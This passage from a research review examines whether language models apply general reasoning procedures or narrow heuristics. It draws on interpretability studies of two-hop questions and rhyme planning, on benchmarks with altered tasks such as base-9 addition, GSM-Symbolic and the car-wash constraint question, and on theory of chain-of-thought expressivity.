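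The idea that language models learn many local rules instead of one coherent picture is still a hypothesis, and the indirect evidence is mixed. The Othello neuron that handles only one line of squares looks like one fragment of a general rule. But Llama 3 models use some of the same neurons for sums written in symbols, words and code, which is evidence that their rules are not all local. A direct test would change one concept inside a large model and check whether every task that depends on it changes consistently.

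## Do language models work through intermediate steps inside a single pass?

A language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas could find the answer, Austin, in two steps, by identifying the state as Texas and then recalling its capital. It could also have stored a direct link from Dallas to Austin, since many texts mention both cities. Researchers call this a two-hop question and call the unstated middle term, Texas, the bridge entity. If the model has to answer immediately, any intermediate step must happen before it writes the first word.

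Working through an intermediate step can require far fewer stored facts than linking each question directly to its answer. Suppose a model can answer 20 questions about the home state of each of 1,000 American cities, such as the state's capital or largest river. With direct links, it needs 20,000 stored answers. If it identifies the state first, it needs 1,000 facts linking cities to states and another 1,000 about the 50 states, 20 for each. It can also apply a new fact about Texas to every Texan city at once.

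### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activate features that favour naming a capital city. The Texas and capital-naming features together raise the score of "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that operates alongside this two-step path.

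The graph describes a simplified replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model then named the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

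In the most informative test, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, leaving Dallas in the text. The model answered "Sacramento". A stored link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer, so the second step must be able to use whichever state the features represent. The swap doesn't show how much each route normally contributes, since the researchers artificially removed one state and activated another. They also selected examples that their method could explain, and they present these as proof that such mechanisms exist rather than as a measure of how common the mechanisms are.

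### Ruling out direct associations

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for both steps across many prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first tested whether mentioning "Superstition" strengthened the model's internal recall of the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then whether strengthening that recall increased the model's use of stored information about his mother.

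For some types of relation, more than 80% of prompts passed both tests. About a quarter would pass by chance if neither change had a systematic effect, so this is good evidence of two-step reasoning for those relations. On average, though, the evidence was substantial for the first step but only moderate for the second. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

A correct answer is weaker evidence of intermediate steps than a change in the model's internal state. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model could correctly answer the United States just by associating an American actress with America. To rule this out, researchers have to exclude questions whose starting point and answer are likely to have appeared together in the training text, along with questions that a model can guess from part of the wording.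 They also need to check that the model knows each fact separately, because a model that can combine facts may still fail if it doesn't know one of them.

Pan and colleagues report that accuracy falls sharply when researchers remove such shortcuts. They also report that models form an internal representation of the bridge entity on questions they reason through, but bypass it on questions that allow a shortcut. Models do far better when the bridge entity is a country than when it is a year. The fall in accuracy may overstate how much models rely on shortcuts, because questions about people and places that rarely appear together also tend to involve more obscure facts.

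Invented facts avoid this problem, because the original training text can't contain a direct link between them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that required two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was a real fact they already knew. They can therefore combine facts they have never seen combined, but learning each fact separately isn't always enough.

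More recent models do better on real facts. Redwood Research tested them without chain of thought on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death (he died at 86, so the answer is radon). Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions correctly. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, better than its successor, Opus 4.5. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is much better at multi-hop questions than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it still fails on some kinds of multi-hop question.

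The three-hop scores are close to what we would expect if each additional hop had the same chance of success. A two-hop question has one link between facts and a three-hop question has two, so 60% accuracy on two-hop questions would imply 0.6², or 36%, on three-hop questions. For Opus 4, the same calculation gives about 10%, slightly above its actual score. The comparison is rough because the questions draw on different facts, but the scores are consistent with models that can take an extra step but do so unreliably.

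### Chains of arithmetic

Arithmetic lets researchers control every step, and stored facts play little part. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 model from scratch on problems such as

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c = ?

The model had to answer immediately. The problems used arithmetic modulo 23 to keep the numbers small, and those in training had up to five steps. The test problems did not repeat sequences of steps from training, so the model couldn't simply recall an intermediate result.

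When the lines always appeared in the order needed to solve the problem, the model solved every problem of up to five steps. It also solved 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step problems, although it had never trained on any that long.

Activation patching by Lin and colleagues suggested that the model calculated one step at a time and passed each result to the next. They patched in activations from two kinds of altered problem. For example, if the original problem was "a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5", where d is 15, one kind kept d at 15 ("a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10") and the other changed it to 9 ("a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4"). When d kept its value, the effect of the patch faded after the second step, as expected if later steps use only the value of d.

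They also restricted how far back the model's attention could reach. Each line was six tokens long. When the model could attend only to the current line, it could no longer solve the problems, but accuracy recovered quickly once it could also attend to the previous result.

Even this model depended on the order of the lines. The value it needed always came from the line before, so it didn't have to keep track of which variable was which. Lin and colleagues then trained a model on the same problems with the lines shuffled. That model solved two-step problems perfectly, but its accuracy fell to about 40% on five-step problems.

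The order of the lines in the test problems made little difference to this model. What mattered was how often a problem subtracted a variable, as in b = 10 − a, instead of subtracting a number from it. The following scores are for test problems with their lines in the natural order:

| Variables subtracted | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| 1 | 83% | 33% | 20% |
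| 2 | 35% | 8% | 4% |
| 3 | – | 12% | 5% |
| 4 | – | – | 3% |

If no variable is subtracted, the model can ignore the steps and add up the numbers with their signs. In the first example, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 gives 9, whatever the order. But if the second line is b = 10 − a, the correct sum is 4 + 10 − 6 − 2, because subtracting a flips the signs of the 6 and 2 it contains.

A model could still solve such problems without calculating each variable in turn, but it would need to know whether an odd or even number of later lines flip each number's sign, which is the light-switch problem again. That requires knowing which lines come later, and when the lines are shuffled, the model can find out only by matching variable names. Adding up the numbers avoids this work.

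Lin and colleagues call the simple sum a shortcut, but it failed on many of the training problems, unlike the word-overlap rule, which gave the right answer for most of the relevant training examples. Each line after the first had a 25% chance of subtracting a variable, so only 0.75⁴, or 32%, of five-step problems had no subtracted variable. The model seems to have kept the simple sum because it failed to learn a better method, not because the sum worked well on the training data. Training on more data did not solve the problem.

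Large language models showed the same weakness. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two, regardless of the order of the lines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B also did much worse. GPT-4o did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two of them, so the number of steps alone can't explain its errors. The evidence that these 2024 models add up the numbers is indirect, because the researchers looked only at the models' answers.

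### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a rhyming couplet by choosing each word as it went and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the second line. They gave it a first line about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

The attribution graph showed that the model had prepared the rhyme before it started the second line. At the line break, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later raised the score of that word. They also activated features for comparisons, which favoured "like" earlier in the line.

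When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the middle of the line to lead up to "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time. In the poem they examined most closely, the intervention worked only at the line break.

This is good evidence that the model can choose a goal and write towards it. Later passes can use attention to read the activations at the line break, so the model carries an intermediate result across passes without writing it down. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They don't know whether their tools missed the planning in the other poems or the model didn't plan them.

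Jenner and colleagues (2024) found evidence of look-ahead in the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Its network is a transformer, though not a language model, and evaluates a position in one pass. In some positions, its choice of move depended heavily on activations at squares that would matter only in later moves, and a probe could often read the best move two turns ahead. The result shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead in a single pass, but looking ahead helps far more directly in chess than in predicting text.

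### Procedures that work on new content

Combining steps is most useful if the model can apply the same procedure to different content. Lindsey and colleagues found an unexpected example in academic references, when Claude 3.5 Haiku was predicting the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year, 1995, is 1959 + 36, but the text doesn't include the journal's founding date. The model combined features for that date with features it also uses for ordinary sums, including one for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

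The same features can also produce a result that the model uses but doesn't output. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the model towards answering 9. They also pass the 9 to other features, which respond to signs that the calculation isn't finished, and the model answers 27.

Lindsey and colleagues found similar reuse across languages. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in all three languages, though only when the new features were several times stronger than normal. They could also change "small" to "hot" or switch the language without disturbing the rest of the calculation. The model therefore doesn't seem to store a separate list of opposites for each language.

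A model also has to keep track of which attribute belongs to which entity. If a text says that Anna lives in Lima and Tom lives in Oslo, the model has to link each person to the right city. Feng and Steinhardt (2024) found that language models add matching vectors to the activations for an entity and its attribute, much like giving Anna and Lima the same label. Because the labels don't depend on the names, this method can work for people the model has never encountered.

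In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) studied whether models also have a general procedure for following a rule such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". They gave two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B prompts in six languages, each containing a rule, eight examples and a new number.

To separate the test from the answer, they also swapped the two answer words in the rule. The number 8 passes the test of being greater than 5 under both rules, but the correct answer changes from "dog" to "cat". They then patched activations from one prompt into another. When they patched the middle layers, the model's answer depended on whether the number in the first prompt passed the test, while in later layers it depended on that prompt's answer word. In Gemma-3-4B, the change happened abruptly between layers 22 and 23 of 34. The middle-layer result met their criteria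 in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language, and it also held for other conditions, such as whether a word begins with a vowel.

They did not find an equally general mechanism for choosing the word. A pattern in the activations that switched between "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly had no effect on "fox" and "owl". In Gemma-3-4B, it still worked for "dog" and "cat" in other languages, so it seems to depend on the words, not the language of the rule.

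This doesn't mean the model learned a separate rule for each pair of words. It followed the rule correctly with both pairs, and the examples in the prompt supplied the words. Attention heads could use a general procedure to copy the right word from the prompt, leaving only the word in the activations. Thavarasa and Sukumar say that their probes found no reusable mechanism for this step, not that none exists.

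Models can also use the same components for different logical problems. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, studied four models with 4 to 14 billion weights as they derived new facts from a list of facts and rules. The models wrote out their reasoning, but each choice of a fact or rule still had to meet several conditions in one pass. The model could use only facts it had already established, at least one rule had to apply to them, and the choice had to follow the search order shown in the examples.

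About 3% of the attention heads retrieved the relevant facts and rules. Heads that read this information were mostly in earlier layers than heads that made the choice. When the researchers removed the heads they had identified, performance on two other tests of deduction fell sharply, while general knowledge declined only slightly. This suggests that the models use the same heads for many deductions. But the procedure is unreliable. On the researchers' own problems, Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the individual steps right and Llama-3.1-8B about 50%.

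### When models skip the steps

A model can know both facts in a two-hop question and still run out of layers before it combines them. Biran and colleagues (2024), as described by Pan and colleagues, found that early layers identify the bridge entity, which links the two facts, and later layers use it to find the answer. Many errors occurred because the model identified the bridge entity too late for later layers to use it. Copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one and running the remaining layers again corrected some of these errors.

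This could also explain why models struggle to combine two invented facts. A model can look up facts about a name in the prompt in its early layers, but a name that results from a first step becomes available only in later layers, which have their own weights and may not contain the same facts. Real facts appear in many contexts during training, so a model has more opportunities to store them where a second step can use them. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but it fits the finding that larger models get better at the first step but not the second.

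Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to find paths through a tree. It learned an algorithm that worked backwards from the goal, one level per layer, and followed several parts of the path in parallel. When the path was too long for this algorithm, the network used a less reliable heuristic that looked only one step ahead.

Training also affects whether a model takes the steps. Pan and colleagues report that the amount of data needed to learn multi-hop questions grows exponentially with the number of hops, although training on shorter chains first can greatly reduce it. They also describe pretrained models that guessed a plausible answer when the prompt contained irrelevant facts, but learned to look up each intermediate entity after fine-tuning.

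Models seem most likely to work through intermediate steps when the intermediate result is familiar and available early, and when they have often used it as a starting point for recalling other facts. They are more likely to skip the steps when a direct association gives the answer, or when they first have to work out the order of the steps. Models can also do both at once, as in the Dallas example. Working through steps lets a model answer questions for which it has no stored answer, and can require far fewer stored facts than direct links would. This isn't enough to make the process a general algorithm, because each step may be a stored fact or a narrow rule.

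## What happens to performance when a familiar task is changed?

Researchers can also test for general procedures without examining a model's internals, by changing a task in a way that shouldn't affect such a procedure. For example, column addition works for any pair of numbers, and a method for solving a word problem works whatever names the characters have. The model's accuracy should fall if it relies on rules that fit only the usual version of the task, but not if it has a general procedure. HANS, the test of the word-overlap rule, worked this way but targeted one suspected rule. Many later tests change a task without targeting a particular rule.

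Changing a familiar task doesn't conclusively show whether a model relies on shortcuts or a general algorithm. Accuracy can fall because the new version is harder or because the model misunderstood the instructions, and it can stay high because the training text also contained the new version.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered the rules of 11 tasks and gave both versions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM-2. In one task, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries whenever a column reaches nine. For example, 47 + 35 is 82 in base 10 but 83 in base 9, because 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over.

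GPT-4 was the strongest of the four models. These are its scores when the prompt asked it to think step by step:

| Task | Change | Usual version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98% | 39% |
| Predict a program's output | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% |
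| Complete a set in the card game SET | One rule is reversed | 100% | 61% |
| Draw a logical conclusion | Premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% |

To check that the models understood the new rules, the researchers also asked an easier question about each one. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given number, and GPT-4 was right 90% of the time. For chess, it always gave the correct new starting positions of the knights and bishops, yet its accuracy in judging openings was little better than the 50% expected by chance.

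Familiarity mattered more than similarity to the usual version. GPT-4 scored 60% in base 8 and 74% in base 16, which programmers use, but 39% in base 9 and 57% in base 11, which are the closest to base 10. A procedure that took the base as an input would not produce this pattern.

GPT-4 had some ability to add in other bases. In base 9, it got 39% of two-digit sums right, 32% of three-digit sums and 15% of four-digit sums. A model that got each column right 65% of the time would score 42%, 27% and 18%, so the results look roughly like those of an unreliable column procedure. In bases 11 and 16, its accuracy fell faster than this. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy on two-digit sums in base 9 rose to 88%. Those examples cover very few of the 5,184 possible sums, so GPT-4 must have used them to apply or adapt a more general method.

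Column addition works the same way in base 9 as in base 10, but 36 of the 81 single-digit sums it relies on have different answers. A model that knows the procedure well could still fail because it keeps recalling that 7 + 5 is 12. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. In their tests, models that did well on the usual version of a task generally also did well on the changed one, which suggests that some of the skill carries over.

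### Rare tasks and unlikely answers

Training on next-word prediction may also make models sensitive to how common a task is. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that models will do worse on rare tasks than on equally complex common ones. It also predicts worse performance when the correct answer is unlikely text, even if the task has only one right answer, and a smaller drop when the question is unlikely text.

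One test uses shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "efmk". Decoding takes the same steps in both cases, but a shift of 13 is much more common online.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated several of these tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to work through a chain of thought before it answers. Earlier models had often done far worse on the rare version of a task than on the common one, but o1-preview did about equally well on both. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy.

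The gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting them alphabetically than in reverse. It also wrote far more reasoning for the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks than for the common ones, even where it was equally accurate on both.

The probability of the answer still had a large effect on accuracy. When decoding ciphers, o1-preview got 92% of the most likely messages right but only 47% of the least likely ones. A program that shifts each letter back would do equally well on both. The model may have been guessing, but a decoder that occasionally gets a letter wrong and then corrects its output towards plausible words would also do best on likely messages, because the correction would make it more accurate on ordinary text and less accurate on strange text.

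### Word problems with new numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 models on variations of GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. They turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Changing only the names had a fairly small effect, while changing the numbers lowered accuracy more. Most models scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, perhaps because some of the originals had been in their training data. For GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, the difference was negligible.

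Adding irrelevant details lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell most for Phi-3-mini, by more than 65%. Llama 3 8B did no better when the prompt included eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail.

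Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models match problems to patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. The results for changed numbers only weakly support this. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 open-weight models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only eight. They also found that the numbers in the new problems tend to be larger than those in GSM8K, so some of the extra errors may be arithmetic mistakes. Some of the eight models had trouble with the arithmetic, while others lost track of which number belonged to which quantity.

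The finding that irrelevant details lower accuracy holds up better, and later work narrows down the cause. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) compares clauses that seem relevant with neutral filler. Filler that contained a number lowered accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, and the seemingly relevant clauses lowered it by 1.5 to 2 times as much. Filler without digits had no measurable effect, so extra length or irrelevant text alone doesn't explain the errors. The models seem to have followed a rule that every number in a problem belongs in the calculation. This rule is a shortcut in the strict sense because it works on typical school exercises, which rarely include unneeded numbers.

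### Newer models

Stronger models are now much less affected by such changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies increasingly severe changes to the same 100 problems that *GSM-Symbolic* used as templates. Only the performance of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed when the problems contained distracting context. Changes of wording and format had little effect on the stronger models.

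*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Performance fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by much more for open-weight models. All the models did fairly well when the transformation replaced words, but the open-weight models did badly when it distorted the syntax or encoded the text visually. This may show that they depend on standard formatting, but they also had to do the extra work of reconstructing the problem before solving it.

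Two models with similar scores can depend on familiar symbols to very different degrees. On the abstract puzzles in *A2RBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro solved 40.9% and GPT-5 solved 39.0%. But replacing the puzzles' symbols with others lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 4.6 percentage points and GPT-5's by 17.7.

### Walking to the car wash

Recent models could still fail on a very simple question posted on social media in February 2026, which asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get a car washed. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the poster had tried Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) quotes a reply that gave difficulty walking as the only reason to drive. The question gives the short distance, an obvious cue to walk, but doesn't state that the car has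 to be at the car wash.

A model that answers "drive" may not have noticed this either, because it may simply favour driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore tested models on pairs of questions. In one version of each pair a hidden constraint applies, and in the other a small edit removes it. Someone who goes to the car wash to buy a gift card, for instance, can walk. The researchers measured

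selectivity = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is how often the model respects the constraint when it applies, and p₂ is how often it acts as if the constraint applied when it doesn't. A model that always recommends driving gets every car-wash question right but has a selectivity of zero.

They tested ten models on 100 pairs. The table shows four of them alongside the people who checked the questions:

| | Respects the constraint when it applies | Acts on it when it doesn't apply | Selectivity |
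|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The human score is somewhat too high because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. Even so, models and people differ less than the car-wash question suggests. The models' most frequent error was applying a constraint that didn't exist. The real constraints they missed were mostly ones that required an object to be at the destination. They respected 73% of these, compared with 92% to 100% of other kinds.

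Li and colleagues also examined how distance and the constraint combine. They took seven models with open weights and measured the log-odds of "walk" over "drive" at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for both a car wash and a coffee shop. A model that reasoned from the constraint would choose to drive to the car wash at any distance. Instead, the two curves had nearly the same shape:

score for car wash at distance d ≈ score for coffee shop at distance d + δ.

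Here δ is a roughly constant shift towards driving, between −2.0 and −10.1 depending on the model. For six of the models, the shift was too small to outweigh the preference for walking short distances, so they switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B chose to drive at every distance, but only because it had little preference for walking to begin with. Its score for a coffee shop 10 metres away was 0.9, and a shift of −2.5 brings that to −1.6, which means "drive".

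A bag of heuristics would behave this way, with the distance and the purpose of the trip each contributing to the answer. The measurement describes how answers depend on the question and doesn't identify any mechanism inside the models. It also applies to answers the models gave immediately, without written reasoning.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, used linear probes to look for an explanation inside two models. The probes identified whether the constraint applied with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. But the strength of the signal they detected correlated only weakly with how strongly the model favoured the right answer (0.13 and 0.22, respectively). The researchers infer that the models represent the constraint but often fail to use it.

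They then copied activations from a prompt that stated the constraint into one that left it unstated. In Qwen3-14B, this multiplied the odds of the right answer by about 590 on average. It had little effect on prompts where the constraint didn't apply, so the copied activations did not just push every answer in the same direction. Copying activations had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B.

The claim that models know the constraint needs more evidence. The probes learned to separate the two versions of each scenario. In the benchmark that supplied the scenarios, the versions differed by about ten words on average, so a probe could have picked up differences in wording. The patching result is stronger evidence, but it comes from one model, which favoured the right answer on average before the researchers intervened. If the finding holds, failing a test of this kind would not show that a model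 lacks the relevant knowledge.

### The lookup-table theory

The economist Tom Cunningham offers a general explanation for such results in a draft note from April 2026, *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*. He proposes that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. Models have more training data than people but generalise from it less well, so their failures should depend more on a task's rarity, relative to its difficulty, than people's failures do. For example, changing the rules of chess might make a typical person play slightly worse, but it would make a typical model play far worse.

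The theory concerns which tasks models succeed at. Despite its name, it doesn't require them to store answers, because a model with many heuristics for common tasks would produce the same pattern.

To test it, researchers could give the same tasks to people and models and fit an equation of this form separately to each group:

log-odds of success = a − b × difficulty − c × rarity.

The theory predicts that c/b is larger for models than for people, and it would be wrong if c/b were the same for both or smaller for models. Difficulty would have to mean something like the number of steps a task takes, because a measure based on how often people fail would already include the effect of rarity on people. Researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as "sufficiently similar". Otherwise, a defender of the theory could explain any success by pointing to something similar in the training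 data.

Cunningham accepts that models can do a rare task if they can break it into common ones, such as multiplying two numbers and then naming the capital of Bolivia. This exception makes the theory more plausible but much harder to distinguish from its rivals. Column addition also breaks an unfamiliar sum into familiar single-digit sums. A model that could always find the right breakdown would have a general algorithm, but under the theory its success would still count as lookup.

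The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-4's results on chess with swapped pieces are close to Cunningham's example. But o1-preview scored nearly the same on common and rare acronyms, and GPT-5.4's scores fell only slightly on altered competition problems. These two results fit the theory only if the models break tasks down well. None of these studies compared models with people on the same items.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, compared people and models on a task they had designed themselves. A player presses four buttons that light up red or green, then says which one is biased towards red. The biased button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. People found it in about 61% of games and the best models did about as well, while perfect play would find it in 68%. With extended reasoning, several models were at least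 as good as people at drawing conclusions from the evidence, but every model was worse at choosing which button to press next. The task's rarity alone doesn't explain that difference, since both skills were tested in the same task. Models may have more practice at interpreting evidence than at deciding what evidence to collect.

### A test designed to be unfamiliar

ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of whether models can handle unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and rules by trying things out. People can solve all of them. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that the best frontier model scored 0.50% at the benchmark's release in March. The lookup-table theory would predict such a low score on a task unlike anything in the training data.

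The best score then rose quickly. The foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. The 62.7% is the fairest figure to compare with earlier scores because it comes from the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% on another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context.

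The rise could reflect a more general ability to learn new tasks, training aimed at this kind of task, or both. The foundation doesn't publish the games behind these scores, so models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions. But developers have known the format since March and could have made it familiar to their models by the summer by training them on many similar games. The scores don't show how much of this training took place.

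Even if a model had trained on similar games, it would still have to work out the rules of each new one, so the result would show generality within one type of task, though not the ability to handle a new type on first contact. Both explanations are probably partly true, since frontier models also became more robust on altered versions of older tests. A better test of generality would be the first-day score on the next unfamiliar format, before any developer has trained for it. The older ARC-AGI-1 can no longer serve this purpose, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on it.

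### Would people do any better?

People also reason worse about unfamiliar content. In a classic experiment, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people have to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They need to turn over the A and the 7, but most choose the A alone or the A and the 4. Most people succeed at a task with the same logic when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18 and they have to decide whose drink or age to check. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) found that both models and people reason more accurately when the content fits what they already know.

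People also become less accurate on unfamiliar content, so a fall in a model's accuracy is not enough to show that it cannot reason, unless we conclude the same about people. The fall in people's accuracy could equally mean that they rely on heuristics too. The important comparison is how much accuracy falls for models and for people on the same items, and few studies have measured this.

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what someone's knowledge allows them to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker can lose track of a long sentence without having forgotten any grammar. Wu and colleagues suggest that people have the competence to add in base 9, even if they make mistakes when they have to hurry. They did not test people, and their results suggest that GPT-4 may also have more competence than its errors indicate. Its accuracy more than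 doubled with 16 worked examples, though it remained below its nearly perfect score in base 10.

This defence is more convincing when a change to the format restores performance without giving away the answer. Such changes mostly didn't restore performance on the paired questions about hidden constraints. Li and colleagues gave four models three kinds of general instruction, such as to think step by step or to list what the goal requires. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction reliably improved selectivity, and the improvement was small.

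Performance on the car-wash question seems to depend heavily on the prompt. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving, the correct answer, in all 100 trials when its prompt contained only a short framework for structured reasoning. When the same framework was part of a longer prompt for a commercial product, it did so in 0% to 30% of trials. Sonnet was evidently able to answer correctly, and the longer prompt interfered. But the experiment had no matching question in which walking was correct, so the short prompt may have improved the model's reasoning or only strengthened its tendency to recommend driving.

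## Does writing out the reasoning let a model run an algorithm?

Chain of thought lets a model apply more layers in sequence than a single forward pass contains, because each token it writes enters the next pass at the first layer. The early layers can then use a result that previously existed only at the top of the network. An 18-layer model that writes 100 tokens before its answer can apply up to 1,800 layers in sequence.

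Writing text also lets a model repeat the same step. To follow a light switch through 100 inputs, it can write "on" or "off" after each one, and every new word depends only on the previous word and the next input. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000, but a model can write as many tokens as the task needs.

### What a fixed number of layers can't compute

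Theorists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits made of logic gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a transformer that answers without chain of thought can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits can solve these problems with a depth that stays the same however long the input is, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input's length. The circuits may use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, which check whether most of their inputs are 1. The result assumes that the transformer's numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

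*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) lists problems that probably lie outside TC⁰, including following an arbitrary automaton, finding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, and solving a system of linear equations. Tracking five objects through a long series of reshuffles is a hard case of the first problem. Nobody has proved that these problems lie outside TC⁰, because it is still unknown whether TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time.

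A circuit of fixed depth can add two numbers because it can check every column for a carry at once. A column receives a carry if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to at least 9. A fixed-depth circuit can also multiply two numbers if it has majority gates. This theoretical limit therefore doesn't explain mistakes on long sums and products, although a particular model may still lack the layers or weights for the parallel method.

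The limit also holds only when inputs can be arbitrarily long. For any given length, a deep enough network can solve these problems, just as seven rounds of combining neighbours are enough for 100 reshuffles. The theory does not specify the length at which a particular model must start to fail.

### What longer chains make possible

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from writing t(n) intermediate tokens on an input of n tokens:

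| Intermediate tokens | For n = 1,000 | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | about 10 | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | about 1,000 | Following any automaton |
| Proportional to n² | about 1,000,000 | Deciding whether a route exists in a network of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | – | Every problem solvable in polynomial time, and no others |

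The middle column ignores constant factors. Later work, which Kolaitis and Sengupta summarise, showed that a transformer with standard attention and logarithmic precision stays within TC⁰ even if it generates a logarithmic number of tokens.

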